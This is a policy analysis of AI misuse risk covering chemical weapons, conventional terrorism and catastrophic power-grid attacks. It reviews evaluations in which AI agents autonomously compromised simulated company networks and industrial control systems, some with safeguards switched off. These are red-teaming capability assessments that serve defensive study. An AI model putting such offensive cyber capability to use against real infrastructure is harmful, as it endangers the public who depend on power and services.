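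These benefits support the gradual view to some extent, because AI would strengthen the defence as well as the attack. But the defensive gains might not offset the offensive ones. Better processing of declarations could expose a government that misreports its trade, but not a terrorist group, which doesn't send declarations to the OPCW. Faster identification would help doctors and investigators after an attack but might do little to prevent one. The group also warns that attackers could try to trick AI detection systems into classifying a dangerous substance as harmless.

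### The likelier harm from guns, bombs and propaganda

In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst accuses AI companies of neglecting ordinary terrorism. Brobst works on military policy at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank. He notes that the companies have hired specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, discuss these weapons repeatedly in their risk reports, and fund outside work on them. He sees relatively little similar effort on guns and explosives, although terrorists kill thousands of people with them every year and some attackers have already asked chatbots for help.

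Brobst's main evidence is a comparison of past attacks. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people by his count, and the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168. The San Bernardino attackers killed 14, and the Islamic State attackers in Paris killed 130. He attributes these differences in death toll largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, and argues that AI could help with all three. He also imagines militants who capture a heavy machine gun they can't operate, then use AI to translate the manual and a training video into their own language.

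The comparison probably exaggerates what information can do. By Brobst's own account, the Oklahoma City bombers had learned partly from military training. The Paris attackers had an organisation behind them. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian write that advanced operations typically need trust, coordination, money and real-world experience. They point out that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and argue that AI cannot eliminate these problems.

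Information could matter little for chemical weapons but a lot for bombs and guns if conventional attacks have fewer difficult physical steps. Someone who already has a gun may be missing only the instructions, while someone with instructions for making a toxic chemical still lacks almost everything else.

CSIS expects the overall effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups usually avoid experiments because a failure wastes money and can expose their members. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. But terrorists do adopt technology that is already cheap and widespread, as the Islamic State did with social media, and a chatbot fits that description much better than a chemical weapon. A group that is reluctant to experiment is therefore not unlikely to use AI, since it can keep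 its familiar methods and still use AI to plan, translate or solve technical problems.

According to the paper, this will probably make less capable attackers modestly more competent, rather than lead to many more sophisticated attacks. The paper also suggests that AI will matter a lot for propaganda, recruitment and fraud. AI can translate a message into many languages, adapt it to different audiences, and keep up long conversations with isolated people who might be drawn to violence. The paper predicts limits even here, because most propaganda fails and most people who see it reject it.

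AI-generated disinformation could also make a chemical attack worse, or cause panic without one, and producing it requires no laboratory. The experts in the Vienna survey strongly agreed that it could increase confusion and interfere with the emergency response. Bajema and Zarka suggest that psychological operations, such as blaming an attack on the wrong party, could have more impact than a chemical attack. This seems plausible for fear and political reactions but much less so for deaths.

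Governments may be a more immediate chemical danger than terrorists with chatbots. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, calls Russia's actions the greatest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in Britain in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and of systematically using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Britain is a political opponent of Russia and therefore an interested party. But none of the alleged uses depends on AI, and limits on chatbots would do little to stop a state that already has the specialists and the chemicals.

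### Whether the judgements still apply to 2026 models

The Vienna study came out in September 2025, and the OPCW group finished its work that December. Companies have released much more capable models since then. Bajema and Zarka themselves warn that "today's assessment could change quickly", and the OPCW group concludes that no single assessment can remain sufficient. Citing either study in late 2026 as if it had settled the matter would overstate its conclusions.

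The argument about chatbots' mistakes is the part of the sceptical case most vulnerable to improvements in AI, because a model that makes fewer errors, or catches its own, reduces the advantage a trained chemist has over a novice. Views of AI agents also changed quickly. Bajema and Zarka described them mostly as something developers were working towards, while six months later the OPCW group wrote that such systems could already coordinate several stages of chemical design with little guidance.

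The physical obstacles should last longer. Better answers from a model don't give anyone materials, a safe place to work or practical skill. Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that advances in robotics could weaken these obstacles, but this will probably happen more slowly than software improves. The argument about intent depends even less on the latest model. But some groups may have ignored chemical weapons because they seemed too difficult, so the argument could weaken if they came to look easier.

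Developers' assessments of their newer models offer mixed evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources, which fits the idea of AI as an accelerator. It also decided to treat several models as past CB-1, which fits less well because that level concerns help for people with only basic technical backgrounds. But much of the testing behind these judgements concerns biology, so neither shows whether the Vienna experts were right about chemistry.

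At least one senior official now uses much stronger language. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, the acting US official for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence programmes, told a London conference in October 2026 that a combination of technologies "is rapidly lowering traditional barriers to chemical weapon acquisition and use", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. Her department includes the agency that paid for the Vienna study.

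Her remark is a reason to ask the experts again, but it isn't strong evidence that they were wrong. She was speaking about highly capable AI, automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones together, so the quotation doesn't show how much she attributes to AI. She also used the point to argue for closer work with industry, and the published quotation contains no data. Repeating the Vienna survey with the same questions and publishing the percentages would be more informative. Bajema and Zarka also recommend testing many models regularly for uplift, which would reduce the need to rely on opinion.

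### Whether a low probability means a low priority

Neither Brobst nor CSIS says that governments or companies should ignore unlikely catastrophes. Brobst describes attention to weapons of mass destruction as "laudable and understandable", but wants companies to give conventional attacks similar importance. CSIS says that small probabilities with catastrophic consequences "justify sustained vigilance", and recommends independent tests of the safeguards that companies use against chemical and biological misuse.

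On expected deaths alone, Brobst has a strong case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that conventional terrorism kills 5,000 people a year and AI makes it 2 per cent deadlier, adding 100 deaths a year. To do the same expected harm through chemical weapons, AI would have to add two percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people. Even a yearly chemical attack that killed 60 people would add fewer deaths than the increase in conventional terrorism.

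Priorities also depend on how much safeguards can achieve and how much of a burden they impose. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with a nerve agent, so refusing it inconveniences few users. Brobst's most important recommendation is stronger safeguards around conventional weapons, particularly on translating technical manuals and designing replacement parts. These requests closely resemble the ordinary work of mechanics, soldiers and historians, and an attacker could use other translation software. Breaking Defense is right that easier access makes people more likely to use information, but a refusal by one chatbot may not make access much harder. Chemical safeguards could therefore prevent more harm for the same burden, even if chemical attacks cause fewer expected deaths.

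Brobst has other proposals that avoid some of this problem. He wants companies to hire experts in terrorism and conventional weapons, and to work with police and intelligence agencies to identify accounts used for illegal activity. Working more closely with the police could catch people whose individual questions look harmless. But he would include accounts that have not clearly broken a company's rules, which puts privacy at risk. CSIS warns that systems for predicting terrorism can produce false positives, because terrorism is rare and hard to predict.

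Uncertainty about the probability is the best reason to keep working on the catastrophic scenarios. A sceptic might be 90 per cent sure that AI adds only a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of a major chemical attack, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 5 per cent. Weighted by the sceptic's confidence in each, the average is about 0.5 per cent, roughly 50 times the sceptic's best guess, and almost all of the expected harm comes from the possibility that this guess is wrong.

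Like the case for precaution, this reasoning depends on a plausible route to harm, and it is stronger when cheap research could reduce the uncertainty. Chemical weapons meet both conditions reasonably well, so a sceptic could support regular testing and narrow limits on AI help with dangerous chemistry, while opposing expensive restrictions until the tests show stronger evidence of danger than the surveys have.

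## What a catastrophic grid attack would require

In the best-documented cyberattacks on power grids, at most a few hundred thousand customers lost power, and they had it back within hours. GovAI's main scenario is a blackout that leaves about 100 million people without power for a week. An AI model that supplied one difficult skill could close much of this gap in scale if that skill is what attackers lack, but it would help much less if they lack the people and organisation to do many things at once.

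### The record so far

On 23 December 2015, hackers attacked three power distribution companies in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power. *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), a report by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, puts the outage at six hours, while other accounts say about three.

Hackers blacked out part of Kyiv a year later. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, the attack affected one transmission substation and lasted an hour and a quarter. It interrupted about 200 megawatts of electricity demand, more than the 2015 attack, but fewer customers lost power. Both times, staff restored power faster by operating equipment by hand.

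In October 2022 hackers caused another outage in Ukraine during a wave of Russian missile strikes. Mandiant, the security company that disclosed the attack, did not say how many people lost power or for how long. UC Santa Cruz (2024) describes the blackouts caused by Industroyer, a family of malware used against Ukraine's grid, as local and hours long. Operators can fix that kind of damage on site and reconnect to the main system, which makes it far less serious than a cascading blackout.

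The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 reached many more sites but caused no blackout. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, says the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They wanted to destroy equipment and data, and they attacked during snowstorms and freezing weather. Grid operators lost contact with the wind and solar farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heat plant, security software blocked the destructive program, and customers kept their heating.

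In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on a second, smaller heat plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers did stop a steam turbine, but staff responded quickly and nobody lost heating. The attackers were probably not amateurs, because CERT Polska found a large overlap with the infrastructure of a known hacking group. The Hacker News (2026) links that group to Russia's Federal Security Service, although two security companies blamed a different group for the attack.

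The attackers' access to the Polish wind and solar farms might have let them interrupt generation, but CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have remained stable even if it had lost all 30 at once. A catastrophic attack would therefore require reaching sites that matter to the grid, not just many sites, and producing the right physical effect at each of them.

Two other incidents in 2026 add a little to this record. *Time To Get Prepared?*, an alarmed newsletter article by Snyder, quotes British officials who confirmed that a cyberattack in July shut down a small power plant for four days. The shutdown lasted much longer than the Ukrainian outages, but the officials said the wider energy system was never at risk. In January, US Cyber Command reportedly turned power off and on in Venezuela during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber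 Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. If so, a leading military power can control part of a foreign grid precisely enough to restore power as well as cut it.

As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). Weather has done much more damage. According to Knake's memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, US utilities reported three cyber incidents to the Energy Department in 2016, none of which affected customers. That same year, 41 weather events caused outages that affected 5.2 million customers.

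### Where "four orders of magnitude" comes from

GovAI estimates that its $100 billion blackout would be four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. One way to check this is to multiply the number of people without power by the number of hours they go without it. A week has 168 hours, so for GovAI's scenario:

100,000,000 people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

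For Ukraine in 2015, using the longer estimate of the duration:

225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours

The first figure is about 12,400 times the second. With the shorter estimate of three hours, the ratio doubles to about 25,000. But a "customer" is an account, and a household account usually covers several people. If each account covered 2.5 people, which is only an assumption, the ratio would be between about 5,000 and 10,000. All of these ratios round to four orders of magnitude, so GovAI's comparison doesn't depend on which estimate of the 2015 attack is right.

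Accidental blackouts have come much closer to GovAI's scenario.

| Event | Without power | Duration | Person-hours | Share of GovAI's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2016 (attack) | fewer than 225,000 customers | 1.25 hours | under 0.3 million | under 0.002% |
| Ukraine, 2015 (attack) | about 225,000 customers | 3 to 6 hours | 0.7 to 1.35 million | under 0.01% |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (accident) | about 60 million people | 12 to 16 hours | 720 to 960 million | 4 to 6% |
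| North America, 2003 (accident) | 50 million people | up to 4 days | up to 4.8 billion | up to 29% |
| GovAI's scenario | about 100 million people | 1 week | 16.8 billion | 100% |

The attack figures count customers, and the upper figures for the accidents assume that nobody got power back until the outage ended. Even so, the 2025 accident was at least 500 times larger than the 2015 attack, and GovAI's scenario is only about 20 times larger than that accident. Large grids can fail on nearly the scale of that scenario, but no attacker is known to have caused such a failure, or to have kept the power off while thousands of engineers tried to restore it.

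The dollar figure is less certain than the person-hours. GovAI's scenario implies a cost of about $143 per person per day. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* reports an estimate by the security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group that an attack cutting off 100,000 customers would cost nearly $39 million a day, or about $390 per customer. At that rate, assuming 2.5 people per customer, a week without power for 100 million people would cost about $109 billion, close to GovAI's figure.

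The 2003 blackout suggests a lower total. Knake puts its cost at $4 billion to $10 billion, or $20 to $50 per person per day if all 50 million people were without power for the full four days. At that rate, GovAI's blackout would cost only $14 billion to $35 billion. The equivalent daily cost today would be higher, because prices have risen since 2003 and many people got their power back early. A second week without power might also cost more than the first, as supplies and fuel for backup generators run out. $100 billion is a reasonable estimate for a week-long blackout, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

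### Dozens to hundreds of targets

GovAI considers two ways an attack could cause this much damage. The attacker could physically damage critical grid equipment, or could trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. GovAI finds that neither route has a single narrow technical bottleneck, meaning one missing skill that would make the rest easy once attackers had it.

According to GovAI, the main obstacle is *operational capacity*, the ability to organise people, access, tools and timing across many targets at once. An attacker would have to combine different capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. A brilliant hacker might get into one power company, but would still need to do something similar at many others, with different equipment and staff, without losing access to the first.

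Knake also expects a major attack to require months of planning, significant resources and a team with a broad range of expertise, and says the preparation could take years. He counts about 3,300 utilities in the United States, which gives some idea of how much an attacker would have to learn. He thinks states are the most likely attackers and doubts that a terrorist organisation would have both the intent and the means. He does expect criminal groups could become a real threat.

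The attack in Poland gives some evidence of how long this preparation takes. CERT Polska found suspicious activity at the large heat plant dating back to March 2025, nine months before the destructive attack, but could not confirm that the same attackers were behind both. If they were, they spent most of a year on one plant and still failed to interrupt its heat supply.

GovAI's finding that the obstacle is operational capacity makes AI systems harder to assess. If the obstacle were one technical skill, a developer could test a model for that skill and add safeguards when the model acquired it. But a model could be excellent at finding software flaws and still leave its user far from able to cause a regional blackout. A model could also make such an attack easier by becoming moderately better at planning, translation, programming and record-keeping, without a large jump on any one test.

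Attackers may need less skill than this suggests, because defences are uneven. Knake thinks security measures would be unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that FERC, the federal energy regulator, had decided which companies must meet its full cybersecurity standards using an analysis that did not evaluate the risk of a coordinated attack on widely separated targets.

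These points apply mostly to states. Knake cites 2014 testimony to Congress by Michael Rogers, then head of the National Security Agency, that China and a few other countries probably could shut down the US grid. GovAI thinks the strongest states may already have the operational capacity for a $100 billion attack. AI would therefore have to provide much more help to a small group than to a state that already employs hundreds of specialists.

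### Why GovAI prefers a $10 billion threshold

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically against it, because a model's ability to help with such an attack should rarely be the deciding factor in adding them. This conclusion doesn't depend on the attack being harmless or impossible.

An AI system that could guide a low-skilled attacker through attacks on hundreds of power facilities would be extraordinarily capable, and GovAI expects that it would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, are a plausible example. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, and that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion. A worm spreads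 without anyone planning each intrusion, so its makers need much less operational capacity than people attacking hundreds of facilities. An attacker with an AI system capable of blacking out much of the United States would probably have easier ways to cause $100 billion of damage.

A leading state may already be able to carry out the attack but hold back for fear of retaliation, so GovAI considers it unclear whether making the attack easier would increase the risk.

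GovAI writes that attacks causing $10 billion of damage seem "qualitatively easier". Attackers who are neither amateurs nor leading states could be capable of them, and AI might help such attackers succeed where they would otherwise fail. At GovAI's cost per person, $10 billion is the cost of about 10 million people losing power for a week. It is also Knake's highest estimate for the 2003 blackout.

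Though easier to achieve, an outage of that size would still be more than 1,000 times larger than the 2015 attack in person-hours. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a smaller scenario in which about one million customers lose power and direct losses reach billions of dollars. At the Dragos and Brattle estimate of $390 per customer per day, that blackout would cost about $2.7 billion a week and would have to last nearly four weeks for the cost to reach $10 billion.

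The attacker in that scenario wants to do serious economic damage and undermine public confidence without making retaliation certain. This is a good argument for a lower threshold, because a state that would never risk causing $100 billion in damage might consider causing a few billion. Safeguards that respond only to the largest imaginable blackout would miss the attacks that some governments are most likely to order.

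A lower threshold would also have drawbacks. More models would reach it, so developers would restrict more legitimate security work that uses the same skills as an attack, and each restriction would prevent a smaller loss. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so a company with a similar standard would have to change its view of which dangers justify special safeguards. GovAI's proposal is fairly cautious, and GovAI still considers the $100 billion scenario useful for understanding smaller attacks on infrastructure.

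It also matters whether a damage threshold applies to a single attack or a year's total. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, claims that cyberattacks involving AI already cause much more than $20 billion of damage a year, which the expert treats as the threshold for catastrophe. Even if that is right, thousands of separate frauds and thefts are a very different problem from one $20 billion blackout, and they are little evidence that anyone could cause one.

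### The Lloyd's scenario of 2015

GovAI examines what an attacker would need, while *Business Blackout*, the Lloyd's and Cambridge study, is mostly about what a successful attack would cost, because insurers wanted to know how much they might have to pay.

Greentech Media's *Cyber Attack on U.S. Power Plants Could Cause $1T in Economic Damage* describes a scenario in which a skilled group spends years placing malicious software in the control systems of power plants in the north-eastern United States. The group identifies plants that lack a protection the industry has known about for almost a decade, and damages up to 50 generators on the same day. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington, D.C. Some of the 93 million people affected get power back within 24 hours, but the rest wait weeks.

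Lloyd's puts the cost of the attack at $243 billion, rising above $1 trillion only in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay only a small part of this. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015) estimates insured losses of $71.1 billion in the most extreme version and describes the attack as improbable but technically possible. Lincoln Daily News reports that the study placed the scenario within the once-in-200-years range of events insurers should prepare for. If the chance were 1 in 200 each year, the expected loss would be about $1.2 billion a year, even using the $243 billion estimate. But that range is a planning standard for insurers, and nobody has observed enough attacks to measure how often one like this would happen.

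The Lloyd's study is closer to GovAI on the scale of the work than the headlines suggest. Knake notes that the attackers in the scenario have to succeed against only 10 per cent of the generators they target. If that figure and the 50 damaged generators describe the same version of the scenario, the attackers target about 500, so they also have to prepare hundreds of attacks. The study assumes they have years and plenty of skill to do it.

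The Lloyd's scenario assumes that the attackers stay undetected for a long time, which is easy to question. The attack in Poland provides evidence both for and against the scenario. Intruders apparently got into a large heat plant months beforehand and were not expelled for good, and the scenario's attackers would need to keep that kind of access at many plants. But the software meant to do the damage in Poland failed at the last step, and the scenario would fail too if that happened often enough.

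Another weakness is how long the power stays off. Knake calls the scenario plausible but expects that the authorities could limit the worst effects and restore power to most areas within days, though some might wait several weeks. The cost estimate depends heavily on the length of the outage. At GovAI's rate of $143 per person per day, losses of $243 billion would require all 93 million people to go without power for about 18 days. Since some people in the scenario get their power back within a day, Lloyd's and Cambridge must assume higher daily losses than GovAI, longer outages for everyone else, or large losses that continue after the power returns. They include damage to infrastructure and business supply chains, which could explain part of the difference.

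The study is still useful, because an insurer can reasonably ask what an improbable event would cost, but quoting its $1 trillion figure as a forecast is misleading. Snyder similarly cites GovAI's $100 billion figure to warn that AI could cause a long blackout "at any moment". GovAI's analysis does not support that timing, and GovAI considers smaller attacks the more useful concern.

### Whether AI agents could supply the missing organisation

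If operational capacity is the main obstacle, software that can do the work of many people at once might remove it, and some researchers expect AI to have roughly this effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI-driven programs could coordinate attacks on several targets at once and let individuals cause disruption that previously only governments could. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI can produce attack plans that used to require teams of experts and could enable automated attacks on thousands of systems. Both works make general claims about infrastructure and don't test them against GovAI's analysis of the grid, so any conclusion drawn from combining them with that analysis is an inference.

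The inference is fairly strong where the obstacle is labour. Suppose a specialist team needs six months to prepare for each target, and the attacker has 100 targets. One team would need 50 years, and a small group can't hire 100 teams as a state can. But if an AI agent could do one team's work, the group could run 100 copies at once, with perfect information sharing and no turnover. Synchronising the attacks would also be easy, since computers are good at doing many things at once.

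Current agents can already do part of this. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists agents that carry out several stages of a cyberattack with minimal human input as an emerging trend. Doing this against one ordinary network is still much easier than doing it against 100 different power facilities. Tests on simulated networks are a better guide to how capable the agents are.

Running many copies of an AI agent helps least when the targets differ. In October 2026, attackers damaged refrigeration equipment in hundreds of French supermarkets overnight. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* reports that there is no confirmed evidence they used AI. People can evidently attack hundreds of sites at once without it if the sites are similar enough. In Poland, too, many of the wind and solar farms used the same types of equipment, and the attackers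 appear to have automated at least part of the destruction. An agent would add something new if it could learn how each of many dissimilar facilities works and predict the physical result of interfering with it, which often takes more than one kind of expert.

*A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that the distributed structure of the US grid has given Americans some extra protection but that this advantage may soon end. AI agents that cope well with unfamiliar equipment could end it. However, copies of one model probably share blind spots. If the model is wrong about a type of safety device, 100 copies may all make the same mistake, whereas 100 human teams would make different ones.

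More targets also give defenders more chances to notice something. If each of *n* intrusions has a chance *q* of staying hidden until the day of the attack, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that all of them stay hidden is:

P = qⁿ

With 100 targets and a 99 per cent chance of staying hidden at each, the whole operation has about a 37 per cent chance of going unnoticed. At 95 per cent, that falls to about 0.6 per cent. Running more agents doesn't help unless they are also stealthier than people. The formula understates the attacker's chances, though, because one discovery doesn't always expose the rest. Early signs of intrusion at the Polish heat plant didn't prevent the later attack, and Knake describes information sharing among US power companies as weak.

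The cost of running AI could favour either attackers or defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that the most powerful AI is becoming so expensive to run that defenders may be unable to use it across all their systems, while attackers can afford to concentrate on a few. This argument is good for ordinary cyberattacks but weaker for a regional blackout, because an attacker who needs hundreds of targets has to pay for capable agents at every one.

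Keeping the power off may be the hardest part of an attack to automate. Once a blackout starts, the attack is no longer secret, and engineers can go to a substation and operate equipment by hand. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that human operators are a barrier that attackers can't reach digitally, and that they help systems recover during and after an attack. Knake warns that modern US equipment may be harder to run manually than Ukraine's was. Power companies could weaken this barrier by giving more of their operators' work to AI, and an attacker would then need less operational capacity to sustain a week-long blackout.

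## What AI systems have shown in attacks on networks and industrial controls

In 2026 tests, AI agents took over simulated company networks without human help. They also reached industrial equipment, but less reliably or with people approving the final step. The tests covered much of the skill needed to break into one power company. None measured whether a model could prepare coordinated attacks on dozens of companies, which GovAI considers the main obstacle.

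Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. It started with chat questions, moved on to puzzles that each test one skill, and now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can measure attack skills safely. A range requires many steps in a row, so an agent has to plan, remember what it has found and recover from failures.

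### A 32-step attack on a company network

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company's network of about 20 computers in four separate sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Every attempt begins with access to the network, so the range doesn't test how a model would get in. A model can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

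In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published later results in a joint assessment in 2026.

| Model | Average steps reached, out of 32 | Full completions |
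|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Completion rates can jump even when a model improves only a little. If every step were equally hard and a model had the same chance *r* of getting through each one, its chance of finishing would be:

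P = r³²

If a model's success rate on each step rose from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent, the share of attempts it finished would rise from about 30 to about 60 per cent. This is only an illustration, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, but it explains how the leading models could go from completing no attempts to completing more than half within a few months.

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. It did not claim more, because the test range was easier to attack than most real networks. Nobody was defending the range, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it.

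### Stronger security and no planted route

AISI then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, on harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network rather than a power system, despite its name. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. AISI tested all three with their cyber safeguards off, so the public would not get the same results from the released versions.

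The models found routes that nobody had put there for them, which answers one of the main objections to The Last Ones. The objection about defenders remains, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that no people or AI systems responded to the intrusions. Zorz adds that a misconfiguration helped the models. The NCSC still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments because of the result.

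Irregular, one of the outside companies that tested Astra before its release, used real products instead of a simulation, giving the models current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

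That last finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assessment, which rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity because the model had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two assessments used different targets and methods, and experts led OpenAI's. In the browser attack that Irregular describes, the testers had switched off one of the browser's main protections. Astra can probably defeat some strong defences when experts set up the work, but it doesn't do so reliably across many products.

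### Tests on industrial equipment

AISI's "Cooling Tower" range is closer to the grid scenario because it includes industrial controls. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but got stuck in the parts that use ordinary computer systems. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial controls. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

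The same version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts at each range are too few to show that industrial controls are twice as hard for AI. If the model had a 45 per cent chance of finishing either range, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower also tests ordinary network skills as well as industrial ones, so the completion rate alone doesn't show which of them caused the failures.

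Booz Allen, the consulting firm that studied the 2015 attack in Ukraine, tested AI models on an isolated copy of a factory's systems. It built the copy in Virginia with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models met all eight of the firm's attack objectives. In the last test, a model took control of the arm and moved it.

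The operators told the models which parts of the network to attack but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Security tools slowed the models and sometimes flagged them, and some equipment refused commands, but the models often found another way. A skilled engineer could have done most of what the models did. The main difference was time, because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

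This is the best evidence that current models can handle industrial equipment they have not seen before. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because a person had to approve any action with a physical effect, and moving a robotic arm requires control of only one machine, which is much easier than choosing the actions that would destabilise a power system. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services and chose the objectives itself.

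A study published by the security company Frenos in October 2026 included power systems, but it tested whether AI models could plan attacks, not whether they could carry them out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes 16,980 tests of ten models. In 2,520 of these tests, the model was asked for a complete plan to attack water, power or other industrial systems. The best three models produced plans that Frenos judged workable in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. Sabin (2026) wrote in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that infrastructure operators "are running out of time".

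The rest of the study makes the models look less capable than the headline figure does. Their rate of complete success was only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish newspaper's account of the Axios article. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos, which supplied the information about the targets, says the study does not show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without a person directing it. A plan with a missing step may still help a specialist who can fill the gap, but a novice might not notice it.

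### Task length at 80 per cent reliability

AISI also measures progress in a way that doesn't depend on any one range. It assigns each of a set of short cyber tasks a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. From a model's results, it then calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of a human expert's time, not the model's.

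AISI assumes that this length grows exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the length at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *d* is the doubling time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of *d*. In November 2025 AISI estimated 8 months, so the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 5.9 in a year.

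The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is removed. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from tests that METR, a research non-profit, ran on general software work.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate predicted. AISI's set has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The limit was 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of what AISI allows on its ranges. Growing from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after it released Sonnet 4.5. The comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model of its time at cyber tasks, but it shows why AISI said the newer models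 had broken from the trend.

AISI can't say how far above the trend the two models are, because its task set can't measure further improvement once a model solves nearly every task. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's tests as saturated. If AISI removed the token limit, success rates would be too high for it to calculate a task length. AISI also says it is unclear whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

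For the grid, the pace matters more than the exact number, because a power company that tested its defences against the AI models of a year ago has learned little about how they would hold up against today's. The tasks are self-contained exercises, such as taking apart an unfamiliar program or exploiting a flaw in a website, and AISI says they cover only some of the skills in a real attack. A model that can handle tasks twice as long therefore does not halve the work of blacking out a region.

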